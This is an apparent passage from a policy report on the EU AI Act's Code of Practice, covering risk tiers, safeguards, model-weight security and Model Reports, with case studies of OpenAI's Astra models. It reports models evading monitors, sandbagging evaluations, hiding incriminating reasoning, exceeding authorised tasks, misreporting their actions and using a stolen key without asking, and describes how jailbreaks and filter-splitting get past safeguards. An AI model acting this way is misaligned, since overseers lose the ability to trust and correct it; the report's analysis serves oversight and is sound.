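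The fourth approach is legitimate if the company has evidence for the smaller allowance. Companies benefit from testing well under this approach, because better elicitation means they have to assume less about what they missed. At 49%, though, the company would be unwise not to build the safeguards. The Code also requires action if a company can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon stop being acceptable.

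If the set has only 100 tasks, a score of 38% is compatible with a true success rate from about 29% to 48%. Sampling error alone could then use up nearly all of the 10 points that the company set aside for under-elicitation, so the company needs either more tasks or a separate allowance for sampling error.

None of these calculations covers the possibility that the safeguards fail. The company has to account for that when it reassesses the model with the safeguards in place.

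### What follows from a negative finding

If the risk isn't acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the company to make it acceptable before proceeding. The company must withhold the model, restrict its release, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also add safety or security measures and go through another round of identification, analysis and decision. The new round starts with identification because a safeguard can change the risks. For example, if a company limits its best hacking model to vetted security firms, criminals have a new reason to steal those firms' login details.

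For AI systems, the Act uses "withdrawal" to mean stopping further supply, and "recall" to mean getting a system back from those who have it or disabling its use. A company can do both by switching off access if the model runs only on its own servers. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can take down the file but can't make anyone delete a copy. It therefore needs stronger evidence that the risk is acceptable before an open release than before a hosted one.

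The rule covers development and use as well as release, so a company that finds a partly trained model unacceptably dangerous can't continue training it on a promise to add safeguards later. The company can probably decide separately for each activity, since a model that is too dangerous to connect to the internet may be safe enough to study in isolation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* similarly describes sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) for research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use; and protection against misuse and misalignment for outside release.

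In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it remains committed to Measure 4.2 because it signed the Code.

### Safeguards that hold under attack

Commitment 5 requires safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the company releases the model. Samwald and colleagues list eight kinds of mitigation, the last of which is a catch-all for emerging techniques. The other seven could all help against cyber offence, but each can fail:

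| Mitigation | How it could reduce the cyber risk | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The model learns less about writing exploits | An attacker supplies the missing material |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | A classifier blocks requests for working exploits | An attacker splits a request into harmless-looking parts |
| Changing the model's behaviour | The model refuses to attack real systems | A jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past refusals) or further training removes the refusals |
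| Staging access | Only vetted security firms get the full capability | Someone steals or shares an account |
| Offering tools to others | Defenders find and fix flaws before attackers use them | Defenders install the fixes too slowly |
| Quantitative safety guarantees | A proof limits what the model can do | The proof rests on an assumption that turns out to be false |
| Making AI agents identifiable and reporting their incidents | Network operators recognise and block a misbehaving agent | An attacker runs agents without identification |

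Suppose the company in the example has added a filter, and expert testers get past it in 4 of 200 attempts. To allow for attackers who learn from their failures, the company assumes a rate of 4% instead of 2%. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who can make 17 of them has an even chance of getting through at least once. If the company closes the account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 12%. Attackers can open new accounts, so the company also has to consider how hard it makes opening them.

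A filter can also block too much. Blocking every question about software flaws, for example, would stop some attackers but also the people who repair the flaws. The Code's recital on innovation encourages targeted methods, such as those that reduce biological risk without unduly limiting useful biomedical work, although it acknowledges that they take more effort.

### When acceptable risks add up

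A company must determine that each individual risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable, but the Code gives no method for combining the individual risks. Even specialists have found this difficult, as shown by the two examples METR withdrew from its template.

A company has to decide whether the overall risk from its model is acceptable, even if it has already accepted each individual risk. Suppose it accepts up to a 1% chance per year of a catastrophe from each of the four specified risks, and its model is at that limit for all four. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4% a year. The company may consider that acceptable, but it has to say so and explain why.

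Adding up expected harm works better when the harms share a unit. A company can add €50 million a year in expected losses from attacks on power grids to €20 million from attacks on hospitals, as long as it doesn't count the same losses twice. Adding a distorted election to either figure is much harder. The company could convert every harm to money, but the total would then depend largely on the conversion rates. It may be more honest to set separate limits for deaths, economic damage and harm to democratic institutions, and to require the model to meet all of them.

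Risks can also make each other worse. The Code lists "compounding or cascading" among the characteristics of systemic risks, meaning that one risk can trigger others. A model that is good at persuasion can trick an employee into revealing a password, which makes its hacking skills more dangerous. A model that tends to exceed its instructions is a bigger problem if it can also break into other companies' systems. If such a model were just below the tier for both cyber offence and loss of control, the company would miss much of the danger by assessing each risk separately. The company should write some scenarios that combine risks, and decide in advance what it will do when a model comes close to two tiers.

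A shared safeguard can also link two risks. If the same monitor is meant to detect both criminal misuse and a model acting on its own, a flaw in that monitor increases both risks. A company that treats the risks as independent will underestimate the chance that both occur together.

The Code doesn't list a model's benefits among the grounds for accepting a risk. A company could still count a benefit that reduces the risk itself, such as helping defenders repair flaws before attackers find them. General usefulness or profit would be much harder to count under the Code's wording.

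### GPT-6 Astra

Commitment 4 binds OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories, but they announced the following decisions under their own frameworks. "Critical" and "CB-1" are company terms, and none of these decisions is a finding by the AI Office or proof of compliance with EU law.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (those the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

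On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, which it was still testing. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company was already slowing the release in August, and OpenAI paused internal work with the model that didn't meet its new security rules. In the Code's terms, OpenAI acted on a risk it could foresee soon becoming unacceptable.

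The final assessment of Astra combined automated tests with work by experts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen this material in training, OpenAI built a new set of 20 more recent vulnerabilities. While working on that set, Astra found and used two zero-day flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

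OpenAI's definition might not be precise enough for a tier under the Code. It doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", and someone could argue that a browser and an operating system aren't enough. OpenAI chose the cautious interpretation, but another company could use the same wording to reach the opposite conclusion. If Critical is the highest cyber level in OpenAI's framework, OpenAI would need to add a tier above it to meet the Code's requirement that at least one tier remain unreached.

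When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber capabilities. Wider access for defenders was to come later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. For other users, OpenAI relied on several layers of protection, including refusals, classifiers and monitors that can stop a task. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got through.

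The system card gives some evidence that this robustness isn't limited to familiar attacks. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak sets came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. Other tests used attackers that adapted over several turns, and Astra passed only if it withstood every attempt. These are suitable tests of adversarial pressure, but OpenAI's own attackers may miss methods that outsiders would find.

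The protections also have a cost for users. OpenAI warned that they might stop legitimate work by mistake, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) contains the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the release. It states that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected and sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. This affects two parts of the safety margin, because OpenAI uses the model's reasoning both to check test results and to stop dangerous actions. Under the Code, a company in this position should widen the margin or find evidence that doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges the need for methods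 beyond reading that reasoning.

OpenAI's alignment results don't fully resolve this problem. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of cases and Astra in none. But in AISI's simulation, Astra carried out unauthorised supply chain attacks far more often than Sol did. The two sets of tests used different situations, so both results can be correct. A good justification would explain why they differ, and would treat the worse result as relevant until that explanation was convincing. OpenAI later added to the system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

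OpenAI restricted access more tightly for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released it to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November and planned to extend access to all approved customers of a security programme over the following weeks. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Two models with the same rating can therefore need quite different safeguards. Astra had refusals and monitors for a broad public, while the main protection for GPT-6 Cyber was the choice of customers.

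### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

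The problem was the model's propensities, so tiers based only on capabilities might not have stopped the release. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become less "lazy" when tasks got difficult, and OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. To catch this problem under the Code, a company can include propensities in its loss-of-control tiers. For example, a tier could begin where the model exceeds its instructions in 1% of a fixed set of tasks, or conceals what it did in 0.1%.

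The decision shows that a company can withhold a commercially important model on the basis of its own tests. It is weaker evidence about the criteria for doing so, because it is unclear from Jain's comment whether "the bar" was a number that OpenAI fixed before testing or a judgement that its staff made afterwards.

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 reached its CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. If these thresholds served as tiers under the Code, the model would need the CB-1 safeguards, and the finding that it hadn't reached CB-2 would have to hold with the safety margin included. Nobody can safely test whether a model helps people build a new biological weapon, so evaluators rely on harmless substitutes and expert judgement. That makes the result less certain than a score on hacking tasks, which is a reason for a wider margin.

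### Can companies grade themselves?

In all of these cases, the company wrote the criteria, ran most of the tests, made the decision and stood to profit from a release. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that commercial interests could easily make companies less cautious. By the time the Code came out, assessments of the industry had found that almost no company had defined how much risk it would accept.

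CSET argues that the Code reduces this problem because companies must set their criteria in advance and so can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. That is mostly right, but a company may update its Framework at any time, so it could raise a tier after a disappointing test result, though the AI Office would see the change.

Outside evaluators may show that the evidence for a decision is weak, but the company still decides how much risk to accept.

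A fixed legal limit would remove much of this discretion. Industry usually argues that a limit would be premature because nobody yet knows how to measure the risks well enough, and there is good evidence for this. METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating, and a limit based on ExploitBench could not have tracked further progress once Astra scored 100%. A limit set too low could also keep useful defensive tools off the market, and one set too high could give companies an official excuse to stop looking for dangers below it.

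But poor measurement doesn't make a company's own limit any more reliable than a regulator's. If the uncertainty is too great to set a common limit, it is also a reason for each company to use a wide safety margin. Without agreeing on a single acceptable level of risk, regulators could start with narrower rules that the Code also lacks, such as a common minimum allowance for under-elicitation.

Because companies must justify their risk tiers, the AI Office can challenge a tier even without setting a limit of its own. Suppose the company in the worked example responds to its score of 53% by moving the cyber tier from 50% to 70%. No rule forbids a tier at 70%, but the company has to explain what it has learned about attackers, defences or the test that makes the higher figure safe. If only the model's score has changed, the company will struggle to do so. The AI Office can also compare companies.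 If one requires vetted access at 50% and another waits until 80% on similar tasks, the AI Office can ask the second company for its reasons.

This depends on the AI Office having enough expertise to recognise a poor explanation, because the public will often have no chance to do so. CSET criticises the Code for requiring companies to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only under limited conditions.

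## Protecting model weights from theft and leaks

Most safeguards that make a model's risk acceptable work only while the company controls the model. A thief with a copy of the weights, the model's numerical parameters, can run the model without the company's filters, account bans or monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

The weights of the largest models fill terabytes of storage. They are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so a thief could generate at least 150 million words for $1,000. The thief would also need the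 model's architecture, the way its parts fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. It cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

Article 55(1)(d) does not define an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. Under Commitment 6, security must be good enough to keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release acceptable under the company's own criteria. The company must protect the model throughout its life, including while it is still being trained. In the data centres that hold the weights, it must limit entry to staff who need it and regularly check for unauthorised people and devices. RAND found that even a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. A company that rents its servers would need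 a contract that lets it verify these checks.

### The Security Goal

Measure 6.1 requires the company to write a Security Goal specifying the attackers its security must withstand. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", and must take into account the current and expected capabilities of the company's models.

The Code's glossary defines the minimum outside attacker as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. They spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and they already have major infrastructure for cyber attacks but no access to the company. This is almost exactly the third of five attacker categories in RAND's report, with euros in place of dollars. RAND defines a security level (SL) for each category:

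| Level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have far fewer resources |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Standard operations, which the top states can run more than 100 times a year |
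| SL5 | The most capable states | The handful of operations to which they give top priority |

The Code's minimum therefore corresponds to RAND's SL3. The Code goes further on insiders, because its definition includes AI models that copy out their own weights, while RAND's description mentions only people and organisations.

The Code's security measures match RAND's levels much less closely. Appendix 4 of the Code lists confidential computing (a way of protecting weights while they are in use) and integrity tests for staff, which RAND first recommends at SL4. But RAND recommends mandatory outside reviews from SL2, while the Code calls for them only if the company's own expertise is inadequate. Appendix 4 also omits supplier security and a second, independent layer of defence, both of which RAND includes in SL3. A company could therefore implement everything in Appendix 4 and still be vulnerable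 to the minimum attacker. It would then have to do more, because Measure 6.2 requires it to meet the Security Goal and treats the listed measures as only part of doing so.

The Code is least clear about state attackers. They count as "other expected threat actors" if the company expects them to attack, and the developer of a model that can break into hardened systems would struggle to argue that no intelligence agency is interested in it. But the Code doesn't specify which states to consider or how much effort to expect from them. A goal of "protection against state actors" could mean SL4 or SL5, which require very different defences. A more useful goal would be to stop the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, while acknowledging that a top-priority operation might succeed.

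AI is also making the minimum attacker stronger. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in AISI's undefended test network was $168, so €1 million would pay for thousands of such attempts, although a real company would probably notice well before an attacker had made a thousand. The company should therefore assume that ten professionals will use the best AI tools they can get. It should also consider smaller and less skilled groups, because two amateurs with a strong model might meet the definition by being "roughly comparable" to ten professionals.

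### The five groups of measures

Appendix 4 sets 25 objectives in five groups and lists measures for each. The objectives are fixed, but the company may replace a listed measure, for example because it doesn't suit the company's infrastructure. The replacement must achieve the same objective, and the company must justify it in the Model Report. The table gives one objective from each group and a substitute measure that could work, although the Code itself doesn't list any substitutes.

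| Group | Objective | Listed measure | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security | Make it harder to exploit software flaws | Regular software updates | Disconnecting an old machine that the company can't update |
| Stored weights | Account for every copy | A secure register of all devices and locations that hold weights | A single storage system that blocks copying and logs every access |
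| Interfaces | Prevent unnecessary access | Explicit authorisation, which the company checks at least every six months | Permission that expires after each task |
| Insiders | Keep hostile applicants away from the weights | Background checks | Supervised access only, where the law restricts such checks |
| Assurance | Check the integrity of network software | Rewards for outsiders who find flaws in public-facing systems | A paid outside team that tests the same systems continuously |

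The general measures are mostly ordinary office security, such as multi-factor authentication and email filters. They matter because an attacker may first compromise an employee who never handles the weights, then use that access to reach them. RAND identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, and leaving one of them unprotected is usually enough to compromise a company's security.

The Code requires the company to encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a dedicated security chip. The company has to decrypt the weights to run the model, but may do so only for legitimate use and in non-persistent memory. The register of copies is as important as the encryption because a forgotten unencrypted copy on a researcher's test server would leave the weights exposed.

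Researchers need to work with the weights every day, but few need to copy the file. The measures on interfaces allow this work while making copying harder, partly by limiting how fast data can leave. A thief could copy a two-terabyte file in 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need 23 days at one megabyte per second, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing the theft. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would do little against theft and severely disrupt legitimate work.

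The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, and others considered such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic. The Code requires the company to limit how many people can bypass the hardened interfaces, but it doesn't set a maximum.

The insider measures include training staff to recognise threats, checking training data for signs of tampering, and running models in sandboxes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so a company can hardly treat the threat from its own model as theoretical. Unlike background checks, access limits also help against a model. A company that uses its model as a coding agent should give the agent's account no more access than it would give a new contractor. The Code supports this approach, since it allows only "required software and persons"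 to access the weights.

To check that all this works, the company must attack its own defences, install tools that detect intruders, and have a security team that responds to alerts. The outside review is the weak point because it depends on whether the company considers its own expertise adequate. Companies that overestimate their security teams are the most likely to skip the review, even though they need it most.

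### Working without confidential computing

Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area of the chip, which even the machine's administrators can't read. The company's key server releases the decryption key only after checking cryptographic proof that the chip is genuine and running approved software.

Suppose a company runs its model on 10,000 older chips that don't support confidential computing, and replacing them would take 18 months. The Code requires confidential computing only "as appropriate", so the company might argue that it can leave it out. It would be safer to substitute other measures and show that they achieve the same objective of preventing unauthorised access to the weights during use.

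Stronger encryption on disk would not qualify, because the weights are already decrypted when the model runs. Nor would a limit on outgoing data, which hinders the removal of the weights but doesn't stop anyone from reading or changing them. The company has to block each route to the memory:

- Other software on the same machine: the company uses these servers only for this model.
- Administrators: nobody can log in to a running server, and two people must approve every software change.
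- An intruder with a stolen password: one administrator's account is not enough to change anything.
- Someone in the data centre: locked cages, cameras and regular inspections make it hard to attach a device.

The company should then test its substitute for confidential computing, for example by giving professional attackers one administrator's password and four weeks to read the weights from memory. Even if they fail, an unknown flaw in the server's software could still expose the weights, and confidential computing would have offered better protection against that. A group with €1 million might well find or buy such a flaw, so the company may need further measures, such as removing all software that isn't needed to run the model.

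In mid-2024, RAND judged confidential computing feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production use. More than two years later, a company can't rely on that judgement without checking what hardware is now available. In this example, it should also plan to remove the workaround when the new chips arrive.

### When the duty ends or doesn't apply

The company must protect the weights until they are available for public download or it has securely deleted them. If it plans to publish them on 28 June, it must protect them until that day, partly because it could still cancel the release after a late test result. It must also protect a retired model's weights for as long as a backup exists.

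The Code doesn't specify who must publish the weights for the security duty to end, so on a literal reading it would end for a version of the model that a thief posts online. This makes some sense, since guarding the company's own copy would no longer keep those weights secret. The company would still have to protect its other versions and report the breach.

A model is also exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it. This exemption is hard to apply to a specialised model. Suppose a company's biology model and the best downloadable model get these scores:

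| Test | Company's model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 60 | 75 |
| Coding | 55 | 70 |
| Hacking | 41 | 62 |
| Virology | 72 | 53 |
| Average | 57 | 65 |

The better reading is that the company may leave its weights unprotected only if its model is inferior to a downloadable one in every capability that matters for a systemic risk. Under this reading, the company must protect the model. The reading fits the Code's aim of mitigating systemic risk, which settles doubts about what a provision means. If the average decided the matter, the company could leave the weights unprotected, and a thief would gain a much better virology assistant than anyone can download.

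A second downloadable model that scores 80 in virology but 30 in everything else wouldn't change the result, because the Code requires a single model to be superior and neither of the two is superior in every area. This requirement is arguably too strict, since an attacker could already download both.

The comparison is between single versions of models, so the company can't count a version of the downloadable model with improved virology skills that somebody could make but nobody has published. It should also test its own model with the refusals switched off, since a thief could remove them.

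The exemption makes sense for theft but less so for sabotage, which the insider measures also cover. An attacker who secretly alters a mediocre model that millions of people use could cause serious harm, even if the weights are not worth stealing. Article 55(1)(d) does not contain this exemption, so a company that relies on the exemption may still have to show that its security is adequate.

### The level developers have reached

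Outsiders have little reliable information about how secure the leading developers are. In *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that a few might be starting on SL4. The speaker said this was a personal estimate and that the companies' levels were not public. The estimate may also predate their latest security upgrades. If it still holds, some developers fall short of the Code's minimum.

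*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), is slightly more positive. It says that measures at the lower levels match industry best practices that most leading developers "might already be implementing". But the report is about protecting the techniques behind AI models, and it doesn't audit any company.

It is hard to tell from a company's announcements which of RAND's security levels it has reached. When OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security rules, it showed that it was tightening its controls, but not which attackers they could stop. A company that claims to have reached SL3 may not have passed any outside test, because RAND offers its levels as guidance, not as a standard. The Model Report should be more informative, because in it the company must explain how its measures meet the Security Goal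 and how far they align with international standards or guidance such as RAND's. The AI Office can then question the explanation, but the public may never see it.

### Whether the minimum is too low

The best argument for a higher minimum is that the most dangerous models are also the ones that states would most want to steal. OpenAI chooses customers for GPT-6 Cyber carefully, but that would not stop an intelligence agency with its own copy from using the model. States also have far more money than an attacker with €1 million. RAND cites an older estimate that North Korea alone spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. Eight of RAND's 38 attack methods are feasible for states but probably not for criminals or insiders, so a company could meet the Code's minimum without defending against any of the eight.

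A developer's algorithms are also worth stealing. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who obtained two years' worth of these improvements could train a comparable model with an eighth of the computing power. An employee can reveal such a method in a short conversation, but the specific measures in Appendix 4 mostly protect the weights.

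The argument against a higher minimum is that companies may be unable to meet it. SL4 requires four independent layers of defence and specialised hardware for every external connection to the weights, and it would slow everyday research. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly conclude that, for algorithmic techniques, an ordinary company can probably achieve level 3, but levels 4 and 5 require major trade-offs and perhaps government support. They expect security to conflict with productivity more for techniques than for weights, so SL4 may be somewhat more practical for weights than their conclusion suggests.

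Experts don't agree on what the higher levels require. Some that RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the first revision of a standard for the highest level, but a written standard doesn't show that anyone can meet its requirements.

SL3 is a reasonable minimum for all signatories, but it's too low a target for a model like GPT-6 Cyber. The risk of theft doesn't become acceptable because better security isn't yet practical. Under Commitment 4, a company must not proceed with a model if it considers theft by a state likely and catastrophic and can't reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But the company itself decides which attackers to expect, and it has a commercial reason not to expect a state.

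Companies can also reduce the problem by starting early. The Code lets them introduce security measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. But some SL4 measures may require changes to how a data centre is built, so a company should use the forecasts in its Framework to decide when to start on them.

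## Reporting the model to the AI Office

A signatory must describe its tests, risk estimates, safeguards and security measures in the Model Report, and give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model is placed on the market. Commitment 7 also requires the company to explain why it considers the risks acceptable. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, and a company meets the deadline even if it delivers the report on the morning of the release, before any official has had time to read it.

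### The argument for release

Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins. The company must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. For the model due for release on 28 June 2027, useful conditions for the cyber risk might be:

- outside testers score more than 10 points above the company's own result on its hacking tasks;
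- more than 4% of expert attempts get past the filter;
- customers start giving the model unsupervised access to industrial control systems.

Each condition corresponds to an assumption behind the decision, and staff can check whether the condition has been met. "If the risk landscape changes significantly" would be a poor condition because the company could always deny that it had been met. The wording matters because a listed condition being met is one of the Code's grounds for updating the report.

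The company must also describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. Specific details are more useful to an official than "We considered all external feedback." For example, the company might say that evaluators got past a filter and that it delayed the release by two weeks to repair it.

### What the model is and how it should behave

The report must describe the model's architecture, training, capabilities and tendencies at a high level, and explain how the model differs from the company's other models. It must cover every version that the company releases or uses, because versions can differ in their safeguards and risks.

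The company must also disclose whether it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. This matters because a flaw in one model can distort the assessment of the next. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor when it tested how easily a monitor could detect misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra.

The report must also include the model specification, which sets out how the company intends the model to behave. It covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's first message).

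Such instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces where they could make unauthorised purchases or leak data. When the models received a policy on when to ask the user for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of bad outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, while Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. An official who doesn't know which instructions a model had during a test can't tell whether the result applies to the model as customers use it.

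### The evidence behind the argument

Under Measure 7.3, the company must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. It must explain how it ran and scored each test, how it brought out the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with human scores, where a comparison exists.

How refusals are scored can change what a test result means. On a test of practical know-how for creating biological threats, Astra scored 63.33%, well below the expert baseline of 80%. But Astra refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90.00%. OpenAI published both figures and used the higher one to avoid underestimating the model. A company that reported only the lower figure could make the model look much less capable.

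The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use them to judge whether the tasks were realistic and the grading was sensible. But five samples will rarely show an uncommon failure. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times. Five random samples would have about a 0.3% chance of including one of those cases, and officials would need about 4,600 samples for a 95% chance.

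The Code partly solves this problem. A company must separately provide any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger random sample. The company decides which transcripts meet that standard, so officials should probably ask for the larger sample whenever a justification depends on a failure being rare.

The company must also compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when testers have brought out its full abilities. In the power grid example, the model might add €50 million of expected harm a year without a filter and €5 million with it. A report that gave only the €5 million figure would not show how much the decision depends on the filter.

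The company must explain why each safety measure is robust enough and what its limits are. As an example of a limit, Samwald and colleagues note that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later instances of that behaviour harder to identify. In the security part, the company must explain how its measures meet its Security Goal and justify any substitutes.

### Outside reports and future plans

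The company must include any available reports from independent evaluators and outside security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. Including a report doesn't mean the company endorses it, so the company can attach a critical report and explain why it disagrees. The evaluators keep control over publishing their findings.

The company must also describe the access and resources it gave the outside evaluators, or arrange for them to send this information directly to the AI Office. Sending it directly is better when the company and the evaluators might disagree about whether the access was adequate. If the company used no outside evaluators, it must show that one of the exceptions applies.

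Some of the most commercially sensitive material concerns the company's plans for the next six months. The company must describe, at a high level, the techniques and assets, including other AI models, that it will use to develop the model further. It must also describe how future models may differ in capabilities and tendencies, and which new safeguards it plans. The AI Office can then check whether the safeguards will be ready in time. Under the Code's recitals, officials are to treat these plans as subject to change, so a company that drops a planned feature hasn't misled them.

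Finally, Measure 7.5 requires information about material changes in the wider risk landscape, such as a new architecture that makes training much cheaper or a technique that makes it practical to spread training across many sites. These discoveries matter beyond one model because other developers may soon make them too.

### The calendar after a June release

The Model Report for the example model is due by 28 June 2027. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the report up to 15 business days later, provided it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification for release and the information about the wider risk landscape. The AI Office could therefore receive the justification up to three weeks before the test results, samples and outside reports.

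The extension applies only to delivery, and the company must still finish the full assessment before release. The Code doesn't specify how a company shows good faith, so the company would be wise to raise this with the AI Office well before June.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 28 June 2027 | Full Model Report, or an interim report if the AI Office accepts the company's good faith |
| 19 July 2027 | Last day for the full report after an interim one |
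| 28 December 2027 | Six-month update, if the model is still among the company's most capable on the market |
| 28 June 2037 | Earliest date on which the ten-year retention period can end |

If the full report arrives on 19 July, the company might argue that the six months run until 19 January 2028. The Code doesn't settle this, so 28 December is the safer date.

The company can skip the six-month update on the same grounds as the six-month assessment: the model hasn't changed, a more capable one will follow in less than a month, or the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk. But a company that skips the December update because it plans to release a stronger model on 20 January will have an overdue report if the launch is delayed until March.

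These exceptions don't apply when something has materially undermined the justification for release, such as a new hacking test that shows the old one badly understated the model's abilities.

When the company itself changes the model, it must finish any necessary update to its model report before the change goes live, but it has five business days after confirming the update to give the AI Office access. For example, a company that confirms an update on Friday 10 September and switches on a new tool the following Monday can deliver the report as late as 17 September, four days after customers start using the tool.

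### How much a public system card already covers

Many developers release a model with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches passages from companies' public documents with the measures in the Code's third draft. That draft had 16 safety and security commitments and the final Code has ten, so the comparison records earlier practice and can't show whether a company complies now.

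The system card for GPT-6 Astra is a more recent example. A system card isn't a Model Report, so a gap in it doesn't show that OpenAI has breached the Code.

| Subject | What the Astra card contains | What a Model Report would add |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training | Three short paragraphs on data and training, which don't describe the architecture | A high-level description of both, and how they differ from earlier models |
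| Evaluations | Detailed methods, scores, thresholds and some expert baselines | At least five random samples from each relevant test |
| Risk scenarios | Three cyber scenarios in outline; the biological ones are private | Results of the risk modelling for every systemic risk |
| Safeguards | A public summary of an internal report | Details that could help attackers, where the AI Office needs them to judge the safeguards |
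| Outside tests | Summaries of findings by five organisations | Any available full reports and the reasons for choosing the evaluators |
| Updates | A dated changelog with explanations, but no version numbers | A version number for each update |

The card is strongest on evaluations. For example, OpenAI compares Astra's 55.78% score on 322 virology questions with the 22.1% average of 36 experts. OpenAI also acknowledges weaknesses in its tests, such as a protein test in which a variable's name revealed how many answers were correct.

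OpenAI selected the examples of Astra's behaviour, so they are less useful as independent evidence. OpenAI describes four of the 34 serious cases from the coding simulation. In one, Astra extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. This example shows the kind of behaviour that was flagged as serious, but readers can't tell from four selected cases whether the monitor missed other serious cases.

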